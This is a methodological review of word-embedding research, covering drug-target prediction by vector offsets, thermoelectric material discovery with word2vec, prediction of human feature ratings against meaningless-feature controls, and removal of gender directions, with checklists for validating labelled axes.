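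$$d+v-\bar g=(d-\bar d_p)+(\bar g_p-\bar g)$$

The part *d* − *d̄ₚ* describes how this drug differs from a typical one. The part *ḡₚ* − *ḡ* is the same for every drug and raises the scores of genes that resemble common drug targets.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also tried a cruder relation vector, the average of all genes minus the average of all drugs. This removes the constant part, so the program just subtracts the average drug from the drug and the average gene from each gene, then looks for the nearest gene. Its first gene was right 12.5% of the time, and its first ten included a right one 38.1% of the time. Using the known pairs therefore improves the predictions a lot, but much of the improvement probably comes from the constant part. Only 634 of the 51,057 genes are targets in the data, so favouring genes like those helps whatever the drug is. Yamagiwa and colleagues don't report how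 well the constant part would do alone.

Counting a prediction as successful if it finds any of a drug's targets also makes the task easier for drugs with many targets. The average drug here has three. If each of a drug's three targets had an independent 32% chance of ranking in the top ten, at least one would do so 69% of the time. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked for this and found a weak correlation of −0.20 between a drug's number of targets and the rank of the predictions, so drugs with more targets did slightly better. They don't report the accuracy for drugs with a single target, which would be a more direct check.

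### What the pathways add

A biological pathway is a group of molecules that interact to do a particular job in the cell. Many cancer drugs, for example, block the ErbB signalling pathway. Yamagiwa and colleagues used KEGG's lists to assign drugs and genes to 129 pathways, and calculated a separate relation vector for each pathway. They tested each drug once in every pathway it belongs to, and counted only targets in that pathway as correct. The table compares the results with those from all drugs and genes together.

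| Method | First gene correct | A target in the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random target genes | 2.0% | 14.0% |
| All genes minus all drugs | 12.5% | 38.1% |
| Average offset of all known pairs | 30.0% | 68.6% |
| The pathway's genes minus its drugs | 45.5% | 81.0% |
| Average offset of the pathway's known pairs | 58.9% | 86.2% |

Counting targets outside the pathway as well raises the last row only slightly, to 60.0% and 88.0%.

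Grouping genes and drugs by pathway improves the predictions a great deal, but most of the gain doesn't depend on knowing which drug acts on which gene. The method in the fourth row uses no known pairs, only the average of a pathway's genes and the average of its drugs, and it still predicts much better than the offset from all 5,968 pairs.

Each pathway also has few possible answers. On average, only nine genes per pathway count as targets across the 129 pathways, so a list of ten could often include them all. The study's random baseline doesn't account for this, because it draws from the target genes of all the pathways combined. The study also doesn't report how well one would do by always guessing the most common targets, or the genes mentioned most in the abstracts.

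In the ErbB pathway, the published lists show that the gene EGFR is a target of 10 of the 19 drugs, so always answering "EGFR" would be right 53% of the time. A fixed list of five genes (EGFR, ABL1, MAP2K1, BRAF and MTOR) contains at least one target of each of the 19 drugs, so it would score 100% on the looser measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues publish their predictions for 14 of these drugs. The first gene they predict is correct for seven of the 14, and always answering "EGFR" would also be correct for seven.

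The pathway's relation vector biases the predictions towards EGFR. It puts EGFR among the first ten genes for 13 of the 14 drugs, although EGFR is a target of only seven. The relation vector from all pairs does so for just one. The pathway's vector improves the predictions for canertinib, putting two of its four targets at the top, while the vector from all pairs put none in the first ten. But it makes them worse for pimasertib, which acts on MAP2K1 and MAP2K2. The vector from all pairs ranked MAP2K2 first, and the pathway's vector placed EGFR and BRAF above it.

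Anyone searching for an unknown target would also not know the drug's pathway. For drugs with known targets, the study has 3,614 drug-pathway pairs, and in 3,612 of them the drug has a target in that pathway. KEGG probably places most drugs in a pathway because of what they act on, so knowing the pathway is close to knowing part of the answer.

A further problem is that the relation vector includes the pairs of the very drug it is tested on. This hardly matters when there are 5,968 pairs. But take a pathway with two drugs, *d₁* and *d₂*, which act on *g₁* and *g₂* respectively. Adding the average offset to *d₁* gives

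$$d_1+\tfrac12(g_1-d_1)+\tfrac12(g_2-d_2)=\tfrac12(d_1+g_1+g_2-d_2)$$

so the correct answer, *g₁*, is already in the sum with the same weight as the drug.

In a separate test, Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the relation vectors without 20% of the pairs, then tried to predict those pairs. Accuracy stayed nearly the same whether the vectors came from 10% or 60% of the data, which suggests that the method doesn't need many examples. With few examples, it also beat TransE, a method that learns its vectors from the known pairs instead of from text. But in this test they searched only genes with a known drug, which is much easier than searching all 51,057 genes.

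### The comparison with language models

Yamagiwa and colleagues also asked three OpenAI models to list the ten most likely target genes for each drug. They conclude that vector addition performs comparably to models such as GPT-4. The results on the same drugs were:

| | All drugs: first gene | All drugs: first ten | By pathway: first gene | By pathway: first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | 30.0% | 68.6% | 58.9% | 86.2% |
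| GPT-4 | 69.3% | 81.8% | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 86.7% | 70.3% | 86.8% |

Vector addition matches GPT-4o and beats GPT-4 only when it is given the pathway and an answer counts as correct if any of ten guesses is right. The language models had less information in that comparison, because their prompt named the drug but not the pathway. When vector addition wasn't given the pathway either, GPT-4o's first guess was right more than twice as often as vector addition's. All three models date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would do against a current model.

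The embedding's training text ran up to 2023 and could include abstracts that reported a drug's target, so these scores mostly measure how well each method recovers relations that were already published.

### Predicting relations from later years

A time split is a better test of prediction. For each cut-off year, Yamagiwa and colleagues trained a new embedding on abstracts up to that year. They treated a drug and gene as a known pair if the two had already appeared together in an abstract, and as a new pair if they first appeared together later. They computed the relation vector from known pairs only. For each drug, they skipped the known targets and counted only new ones as correct.

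| Cut-off | Drugs tested | First gene correct | A new target in the first ten | Random target genes, first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 48 | 33.3% | 62.5% | 83.5% |
| 1985 | 272 | 16.5% | 43.8% | 38.2% |
| 1995 | 369 | 7.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| 2005 | 256 | 6.2% | 35.2% | 9.8% |
| 2015 | 131 | 10.7% | 32.8% | 6.2% |
| 2020 | 48 | 2.1% | 27.1% | 8.1% |

The high scores for 1975 mean little, because so few target genes had appeared by then that random guessing scored higher. From 1995 on, the method clearly beats random guessing. About a third of drugs had a new target among the top ten genes, though the top gene was usually wrong. The 2.1% for 2020 represents a single drug. The study reports no nearest-gene or most-common-target baseline for these years, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the offset.

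The split rules out the most obvious leak, since the drug and gene had never appeared in the same abstract. But earlier abstracts could still reveal the target without naming the gene, for example by calling the drug a beta blocker. The full text of a paper may also name a target that its abstract leaves out. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that their dates don't fully match the years of discovery. They did not look for earlier evidence behind the successful predictions, so some of the "new" relations may already have been common knowledge.

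Other features of the test make the method look worse than it is. For the 2020 cut-off, the data contain 5,909 drug-gene pairs, of which 2,603 were known and 61 were new. The remaining 3,245, more than half, had apparently still not appeared together in any abstract by 2023. Predicting one of these pairs counts as an error, even though KEGG lists the gene as a target of the drug.

With pathway vectors, the share of drugs with a new target in the first ten rises to between 56% and 66% for cut-offs from 1990 to 2020. These figures are less trustworthy because the pathway lists are recent, so KEGG may have put a drug in a pathway based on the very target that the program is supposed to predict.

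### Genes that only share a theme

Some predictions counted as wrong may be right. For masoprocol, a drug for a skin condition, the top prediction using the pathway's vector was ALOX5. KEGG doesn't list ALOX5 as a target of the drug, but the gene encodes a lipoxygenase, a type of enzyme that masoprocol reportedly inhibits.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also defend much weaker predictions. They consider the high rank of TP53 for masoprocol justified because mutations in that gene contribute to the skin condition the drug treats. For poziotinib, a lung cancer drug, the vector from all pairs gave high ranks to ROS1, EML4 and ALK, which are important in lung cancer but aren't listed as its targets. These genes belong to the same subject as the drug, as *leash* does with *dog*, but they don't have the relation to it that the offset is supposed to represent. A biologist who already knows the prediction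 can probably find such a link between a cancer drug and almost any well-studied cancer gene.

### Ranking materials by their closeness to one word

The best-known example of such predictions comes from materials science, and it uses similarity to a word instead of an offset. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, looked for new thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity. They trained word2vec on 1.5 million abstracts and ranked materials by their similarity to the word *thermoelectric*. They excluded any material that had already appeared in an abstract with *thermoelectric* or a related term.

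Each material's score compares the word vector of *thermoelectric* with the material's context vector. Word2vec trains these two kinds of vector to predict which words occur together, so the score estimates how likely a material is to appear alongside *thermoelectric*, even though it never has. For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ ranked third because it has strong links to words such as *chalcogenide*, *band gap* and *optoelectronic*, which are also linked to *thermoelectric*.

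Tshitoyan and colleagues first checked the ranking against physics calculations of the power factor, which measures a material's electrical performance as a thermoelectric but not how well it conducts heat. The top ten candidates averaged 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. This is good evidence because the calculations don't depend on what anyone wrote, although ten materials is a small sample.

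They also used a time split, with 18 cut-off years from 2001 to 2018. On average, the top 50 materials for each year were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in the literature as thermoelectrics within five years, and three times as likely as a random material with a band gap. The second comparison is fairer, because most thermoelectrics need a band gap and any chemist would start with materials that have one.

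Of the top five predictions for 2009, CuGaTe₂ turned out to be one of the best thermoelectrics known, and researchers suggested two others eight or nine years later. By 2019 nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain toxic or expensive elements. A manual search of the literature also found that 48 of the first 150 predictions from the full set of abstracts had already been studied as thermoelectrics in papers outside the collection. That supports the ranking, but it also shows that a pair missing from the training text may already be known.

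Later work also raised the question of whether the time split identifies good materials or only materials that researchers were about to study. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (Sourati and Evans, 2023) repeated the test for 2001 with a model that ignores most of the text and instead uses which scientists had written about which materials. For thermoelectrics and two other kinds of material, the model predicted later publications about twice as precisely as word2vec. Information about authors accounts for only part of the improvement, because the model still did substantially better than word2vec without it. Leaving out irrelevant words also seems to help.

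Sourati and Evans then made the model prefer plausible materials that few researchers were likely to think of. Scientists were less likely to publish on these materials, but up to a point they scored better in physics calculations than the ones scientists did publish on. A prediction can therefore fail a time split because nobody tested it, or pass because its topic was popular. The same could be true of genes, since a heavily studied gene is more likely to appear in an abstract with any given drug.

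Laboratory measurements are the real test. Li₃Sb was among the ten candidates with calculated power factors. One experiment measured a low figure of merit for it, 0.3, although the analysis suggested that values above 0.7 were possible. Yahyaoglu, Soldi and colleagues also made the material in *Stress/Pressure-Stabilized Cubic Polymorph of Li3Sb with Improved Thermoelectric Performance*, but they say it was of interest because of predictions from physics calculations. So their work isn't evidence that the word vectors led anyone to a discovery.

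Researchers have since moved towards embeddings from language models. In *Leveraging language representation for materials exploration and discovery* (2024), Qu, Xie and colleagues use them to recommend thermoelectrics, and check the recommendations with calculations and experiments. *Large Language Model Assisted Discovery of Optimal Dopants for Enhanced Thermoelectric Performance* (2026) predicts performance from a material's chemical formula and tests selected candidates in simulations. But in *Word embeddings as autonomous predictors in materials design* (2026), Radaković, Batalović and Novaković still use static vectors of chemical elements to predict properties of compounds, and examine how much those vectors vary with the training text.

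### A procedure for using analogy predictions

Someone who wants to use this method for drugs and genes could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off year and train the embedding only on text from before it. Apply the same cut-off to the known pairs and to any pathway lists.
2. Leave out every pair of a drug when calculating the relation vector used to test that drug.
3. Run simpler methods on the same drugs and candidate genes: the nearest gene, the most common targets, the most frequently mentioned genes, and the constant part of the relation vector without the drug. If the full method doesn't beat all of them, the offset isn't adding anything useful.
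4. Report the results separately for drugs with one target and drugs with several.
5. For the successful predictions, search full papers and patents from before the cut-off for signs that the relation was already known.
6. Mix the top new candidates with genes from the simpler methods and some random ones. Ask experts to judge which genes the drug could plausibly act on, without telling them where each gene came from.
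7. Test the candidates that the experts prefer in the laboratory, along with a few of the control genes.

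## Checking a labelled axis with random controls and by removal

Researchers can check an axis's label in two ways that are stronger than reading the words at its ends. They can train a model to predict people's ratings of a quality from word vectors, and see whether it does better than the same model trained on meaningless ratings. They can also delete an axis from the embedding and check whether the quality it is named after has disappeared. An embedding can pass the first test, or seem to pass the second, for reasons that have little to do with the label.

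### Predicting human ratings from word vectors

Property inference means training a model to predict human-rated features of a word from its vector. If the model predicts well for words it wasn't trained on, researchers usually conclude that the embedding encodes those features.

Many of these studies use ratings that Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published in 2016. They chose 65 features, such as Colour, Taste, Pain and Fearful, each linked to a kind of experience that a known brain system processes. Online workers then rated, from 0 to 6, how strongly each of 535 words relates to each feature. *Dog* got 5.4 for Vision and 0.4 for Cognition, while *love* got 0.8 for Vision and 4.5 for Cognition. According to *A test of indirect grounding of abstract concepts using multimodal distributional semantics*, the words are 434 nouns, 62 verbs and 39 adjectives, and they fall into 47 categories,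 including visual properties and social events.

*Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings* (2020) points out that having only 535 words severely limits the dataset. A regression that works could estimate ratings for the rest of the vocabulary and, with contextual embeddings, for each use of a word.

The usual method is partial least squares regression. It compresses each word vector into a small number, *k*, of values that vary with the ratings as much as possible, then predicts all the ratings from those values. Keeping *k* small matters because a model with hundreds of inputs could otherwise memorise the ratings of 535 words.

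Utsumi predicted the Binder ratings from static embeddings in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018), and extended the work in 2020. Chersoni, Santus and colleagues compared eight static embeddings with the language models ELMo and BERT in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features* (2021). For ELMo and BERT, they averaged each word's vectors from 1,000 sentences. They left out one word at a time, trained the regression on the others and predicted the missing word's ratings.

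They measured success by two rank correlations between the predicted and real ratings, one across the 65 features of each word and the other across all the words for each feature.

| Vectors | Across features, within a word | Across words, within a feature |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| word2vec | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| fastText | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| word2vec, trained on grammatical relations | 0.82 | 0.77 |
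| BERT | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random numbers | 0.20 | −0.01 |

BERT's predictions were also specific enough to identify many of the words. In 30% of cases, the predicted ratings were closer to the right word's real ratings than to those of any other word. The right word was among the ten closest in 76% of cases, compared with 1% for random vectors.

Features about thinking, causes and social life were the easiest to predict, while many about space, time and the senses were harder. Utsumi had found much the same. Both studies suggest that text is a good source of information about abstract qualities but a poor source for what people learn by seeing and touching things.

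Chersoni and colleagues then predicted ratings for new words and trained classifiers on them. The classifier for animate nouns relied most on the ratings for Face, Body and Human, and the one for cooking verbs relied most on Taste, Temperature and Smell. These features suit their categories, which is some evidence that the predicted ratings mean what their names suggest for words outside the original 535.

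### Good scores for meaningless features

A regression can also score well on meaningless features. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Prediction is not Explanation*, using BERT's static input vectors and three sets of features. These were the Binder ratings and two collections of properties that people had listed for words, such as "is a bird" for *raven*. The McRae collection has 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, and the Buchanan collection has 4,436 words and 3,981 properties.

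They replaced the real features with three kinds of meaningless ones:

- random numbers for every word and feature
- shuffled features, which gave each word as many properties as before, but random ones
- letter counts, in which the value is the difference in length between the word and the feature's name, so *dog* gets 3 for Vision.

They also predicted the real features from themselves, to see how well the regression does when its input contains all the information it needs. For the two lists of properties, the score is F1, which combines the share of the top ten predictions that are right with the share of the word's properties that these ten include. A perfect F1 is 1. For the Binder ratings, the score is a rank correlation.

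| Features to predict | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real, from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Letter counts, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the Binder words, the regression predicted letter counts almost as well as it predicted human ratings. In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced only the category names in the McRae properties, so that a raven might be called a building instead of a bird. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that accurate predictions don't show that an embedding encodes the predicted features.

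Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, repeat these results and draw a more sweeping conclusion. They write that shuffled features scored nearly as well as real ones, but in their own table shuffled features scored 0.30 and real ones 0.74 for Binder, and 0.10 and 0.25 for McRae. They also tested attention maps, which show how much each word in a sentence contributes to the vectors of the others in a language model. The maps still seemed to show linguistic relations after the researchers shuffled the input vectors, so a plausible map wasn't evidence of such relations either.

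### What the meaningless features measure

The letter counts are easier to predict than they seem, because many words share nearly the same ranking of features. The table compares real ratings with letter counts for seven of the Binder features:

| | Vision | Bright | Cognition | Benefit | Harm | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog*, real | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
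| *love*, real | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| *dog*, letters | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| *love*, letters | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

Using *dog* to predict *love* would give a rank correlation of 0.32 for the real ratings and 1 for the letter counts. A model that ignored the word vectors and gave every word the same feature ranking would therefore do well for short words. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe their correlation as a comparison of feature rankings, which suggests that they calculated it within each word, where this matters most.

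For a long word, the model also needs some information about the word's length. If the word has ten letters, features with nine-letter names get low values and those with four-letter names get high ones. BERT's vectors may well contain this information, since common words tend to be short. The letter counts don't describe a word's meaning, but predicting them isn't necessarily a mistake.

Shuffling the features probably left common properties common, so a model could still do fairly well by listing the same ones for every noun. That would explain the reported F1 of 0.10 for shuffled features, which is about 20 times what uniformly random properties would give. If each noun got 13 properties at random, with all 2,526 equally likely, ten guesses about an unseen noun would contain an average of 0.05 correct ones, for an F1 of about 0.005 whatever the method.

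Ratings and lists of properties both need a baseline that ignores the word. For ratings, it predicts each feature's average, and for lists, it always predicts the most common properties. Chersoni and colleagues' random vectors come close to such a baseline, and their score of 0.20 within words shows how much of a score can come from the features alone.

Changing the category names probably had little effect because most properties stayed the same. *Raven* has three category names, while the average noun has 13 properties in all. Still, one might expect a larger drop, because names such as "animal" apply to many nouns and should be among the easiest properties to predict. Scoring the category names separately would show how much the change mattered.

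Even predicting the McRae properties from themselves gives a score of only about 0.27. Two thirds of the properties belong to only one noun, so a model can't learn them from the other nouns. The regression also has to compress everything into 25 values. With a ceiling this low, a score of 0.25 is little evidence of how much the vectors contain, and it can't be compared with scores from another dataset. A different method might have a higher ceiling than this regression.

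### Why similar words are enough

A regression can predict a quality without finding anything specific to it, because similar words tend to have similar ratings. This is easiest to see with ordinary least squares, a simpler relative of partial least squares. Let the rows of *X* be the training words' vectors and the rows of *Y* their ratings. The predicted ratings for a new word with vector *x* are

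$$\hat y = \big[x\,(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}\big]\,Y$$

The part in brackets contains one weight for each training word. These weights depend only on the word vectors, so they are the same for every feature. The prediction for *raven* is a weighted sum of the ratings of words such as *crow* and *hammer*, and words with vectors similar to that of *raven* usually contribute most. In partial least squares the weights also depend on the ratings, but similar words still get similar predictions.

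A regression on word vectors can predict a property nobody has ever written about. Suppose someone invents a quality and rates every animal 5, every food 3 and every tool 1. The regression will predict about 5 for an animal that wasn't in the training data, because the vectors contain the word's category, which is all the information this prediction needs.

Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore also tested whether the predicted features preserve the similarities between words. For each word, they measured what share of its ten nearest neighbours according to the real features were also among its ten nearest according to the predicted ones. For Binder, the share was 0.56 with real ratings, 0.30 with letter counts and 0.19 with shuffled or random features. The test set had about 54 words, a tenth of the total, so guessing would give 10/53, or 0.19, the same score as the shuffled and random features.

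They conclude that property inference recovers similarities between words rather than individual features. That reading is reasonable, but BERT's vectors do contain information that helps estimate ratings of new words. In Chersoni and colleagues' study, the correlation across words was 0.77 with BERT and −0.01 with random vectors. Listing the same features for every word can't explain that difference.

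Showing that the information concerns taste rather than food in general would require comparing words within a category. A regression that captures taste should rate *lemon* higher than *rice*, while one that only distinguishes food from other things would rate them about the same. A simple baseline is to give each word the average rating of its category and measure how much the word vectors improve on that.

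### Describing how words changed their meaning

Predicted ratings can be useful even if it's unclear exactly what the regression has learned. Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026) use them in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* to describe how English words changed in meaning between the 1910s and the 2000s. They trained a linear model to predict the 65 Binder ratings from BERT's vectors. For each of 8,570 words, they subtracted the average predicted ratings in the 1910s from those in the 2000s.

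*Plane* rose in Motion, Audition and Path as its main meaning moved from flat surfaces to aircraft. *Terrific* rose in Pleasant and Happy, and fell in Harm, Unpleasant and Fearful. *Bluegrass* became more strongly related to sound when it came to mean a kind of music. *Explorer* became less strongly related to humans because many of its later uses referred to the web browser Internet Explorer. The researchers checked such cases by clustering each word's uses and reading examples from every cluster.

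Subtracting one period's ratings from the other's also avoids one problem with the meaningless features. If a feature gets a high rating for nearly every word, its ratings are high in both periods and largely cancel out.

Oda and colleagues also tried to measure how much each word had changed, using 37 words that people had already scored. The best correlation with the human scores was 0.645 without the Binder ratings and 0.667 with them. With so few words, this difference could easily be due to chance, so the better argument for the method is that people can read its results.

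Known examples gave mixed results. Among words that had become more positive, *terrific* had the largest shift of all 8,570 words, but *brilliant* hardly changed, because it had acquired its positive meaning around 1739. Words such as *abuse* and *trauma* became more negative, as earlier research had suggested.

The researchers also report that words tend to become more negative. About three quarters rose on a negative feature, compared with about half on a positive one. But each word's negative score was its largest change on any of seven features, while its positive score was its largest change on either of two. If every feature were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 99% of words would rise on at least one of the seven negative features and 75% on at least one of the two positive ones. The features aren't independent, so the real figures would be lower, but the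 comparison still favours negative changes.

### Deleting a gender dimension

Deleting an axis tests a label in a different way. If an axis of length 1, *g*, holds a concept, then subtracting each word's score on it should remove the concept:

$$w' = w-(w\cdot g)\,g$$

Every word now scores 0 on *g*. If *g* is one of the embedding's dimensions, this is the same as setting that dimension to zero.

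Researchers have tried this most often with gender, because they want to prevent programs from treating men and women differently. In 2022, Şenel and colleagues used BiImp to train word2vec with one dimension that runs from male to female. Professions' scores on this dimension matched people's ratings of gender stereotypes better than their scores on the offset between *she* and *he*. The training therefore seems to have put a lot of gender information in the labelled dimension.

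They next deleted the dimension and measured how much gender was left, using the average absolute cosine between words that should be neutral and the offset *she* − *he*. After the deletion, this was between 0.040 and 0.047 in versions whose other dimensions represented WordNet groups. Random directions in 300 dimensions would give 0.046, so by this measure almost nothing remained. The deletion barely changed accuracy on analogies about meaning, which was 79.0% before and 79.2% after in the version with only a gender dimension.

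A more practical test used 397,907 short biographies of people in 28 occupations. A classifier had to predict each person's occupation from the average vector of the words in their biography. Şenel and colleagues calculated how often it recognised the occupation for women and for men. If it recognised 80% of female surgeons and 90% of male ones, the gap for surgeons would be 0.10. The table gives the average gap over all occupations:

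| Embedding | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.717 | 0.094 |
| Gender direction removed from neutral words | 0.700 | 0.105 |
| Gender direction removed from all words | 0.699 | 0.087 |
| BiImp, and gender direction removed from all words | 0.697 | 0.066 |

In the last three rows, the researchers computed a gender direction from pairs such as *she* and *he* and removed it. In the second row, they left out words such as *mother* and *king*, whose meaning includes gender, and the gap was larger than in the original embedding. A lower cosine with *she* − *he* therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer classifier.

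The combination with BiImp reduced the gap by 30%, from 0.094 to 0.066, but lowered accuracy by 2 points. Most of the reduction seems to come from BiImp, since removing the direction from ordinary word2vec only reduced the gap to 0.087. However, the table has no result for deleting the gender dimension alone, or for BiImp without any removal, so it doesn't show which step helped.

The gap may remain because the vectors still contain information about gender, or because women and men in the same occupation have biographies that describe different kinds of work. Şenel and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier could still tell male from female words after the deletion.

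### Gender in the remaining dimensions

Gonen and Goldberg had already done this test on two other embeddings in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019). In the first, the method from the 2016 paper *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* had removed a gender direction from all words that should be neutral. The second, GN-GloVe, resembles BiImp. Its training concentrates gender in the last dimension so that users can leave that dimension out.

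They removed words with an explicit gender from the test and labelled the rest as male or female by their score on *he* − *she* before debiasing. Then they split the 1,000 words with the strongest scores into two clusters with k-means and compared the clusters with the labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Half the words in each test were labelled male and half female, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

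| | Clusters matching gender | Classifier correct |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| word2vec without the gender direction | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| GloVe | 100% | 98.7% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.5% |

Most of the gender information was still there. The reason is that deleting one direction hardly changes which words are similar. If *w* and *v* are two word vectors, their dot product after the deletion is

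$$w'\cdot v' = w\cdot v-(w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* both score −0.3 on the gender axis and have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, while *captain* scores 0.3 and has a cosine of 0.1 with *nurse*. After the deletion, *nurse* has a cosine of 0.56 with *receptionist* and 0.21 with *captain*. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it's still near other words for jobs that people associate with women.

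Gonen and Goldberg confirmed this for a list of professions by counting how many of each profession's nearest neighbours were words that had scored as male before the gender direction was removed. In word2vec, the correlation between this count and the profession's original gender score was 0.75 before the removal and 0.61 after it. A program that sorts job applications could therefore still learn to rank them higher for containing words associated with men, even if all of those words score zero on the gender axis.

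The figures probably exaggerate how much gender remains in typical words, because the tests used the words with the strongest original scores. Some of the strongest female words, such as *bra*, *mums* and *breastfeeding*, are not just stereotypes, so one would expect them to be recognisable. Gonen and Goldberg also don't say whether they left out GN-GloVe's gender dimension before the tests. If they kept it, the classifier's 96.5% would be unsurprising.

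### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

Later methods try to remove the concept itself instead of a direction chosen in advance. In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to recognise gender, deletes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until the classifiers fail. In 2023 Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, which computes the smallest change to the vectors that prevents linear classifiers from detecting the concept.

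If two groups of words have the same average vector, no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss (the penalty for errors that its training minimises) than one that gives every word the same prediction. Deleting a single axis makes the averages equal if that axis is the difference between them. The gender direction in the 2016 method came from ten pairs such as *she* and *he*, so the group averages of the thousands of other words that Gonen and Goldberg tested could still differ after its removal.

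Information about gender can remain even when the two groups have equal averages. Suppose two male words are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two female words are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have an average of (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for each male word and −1 for each female word. A classifier that isn't limited to straight lines, such as Gonen and Goldberg's, can use this to tell the groups apart. The guarantee also covers only the words and labels used to compute the deletion, so other words may still reveal gender.

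### "This axis" and "only this axis"

An axis can have the right label even if someone can still recover the concept after deleting it. Suppose two dimensions are both 1 for male words and −1 for female words. Each represents gender perfectly, but deleting one leaves all the information in the other. Gonen and Goldberg's results therefore contradict the claim that only the gender direction carries gender, but that direction could still carry it. They say that the gender direction is a good indicator of bias but doesn't capture all of it.

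The weaker claim is enough for measuring how strongly words relate to gender, but deleting gender from the embeddings requires the stronger one.

Even if deleting an axis removes the concept in its label, that doesn't prove the label is good, because the deletion also removes part of every scale that overlaps with the axis. One should therefore also test concepts the label doesn't mention, and compare the results with those of deleting other axes along which the words are spread just as widely.

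### A checklist

Any labelled axis can be checked against axes built from random words. For example, an axis for danger might be built from seed words such as *dangerous* and *safe* and compared with people's ratings. It helps to use many random lists, each the same length as the real one and with words about as common. If 80 of 1,000 random axes match the ratings at least as well as the real axis, a match that good would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

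| Check | How to do it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Random word lists | Build axes from random words in the same way and score them on the same ratings | Many random axes predict danger about as well as the real one |
| Held-out words | Test only words that played no part in building or adjusting the axis | The axis ranks the words used to build it correctly, but puts *alligator* and *dolphin* in the wrong order about half the time |
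| Retraining | Train the embedding again, rebuild the axis from the same seed words and compare the scores of all words. If the axis has no seed words, align the embeddings first | The words at the top change, or the two sets of scores have a low correlation. ICA can fail this check even when only the ICA is repeated |
| Other seed words | Replace the seed words with others that fit the label equally well, such as *risky* and *harmless* | The order of the words changes a lot, or a difference between two corpora disappears, as happened with some published seed lists |
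| Removal | Delete the axis, then try to predict danger from what is left, using both linear and non-linear models. Test other qualities too | Danger is as easy to predict as before, so the axis isn't the only one that carries it. If size or unpleasantness becomes equally hard to predict, the label is too narrow |
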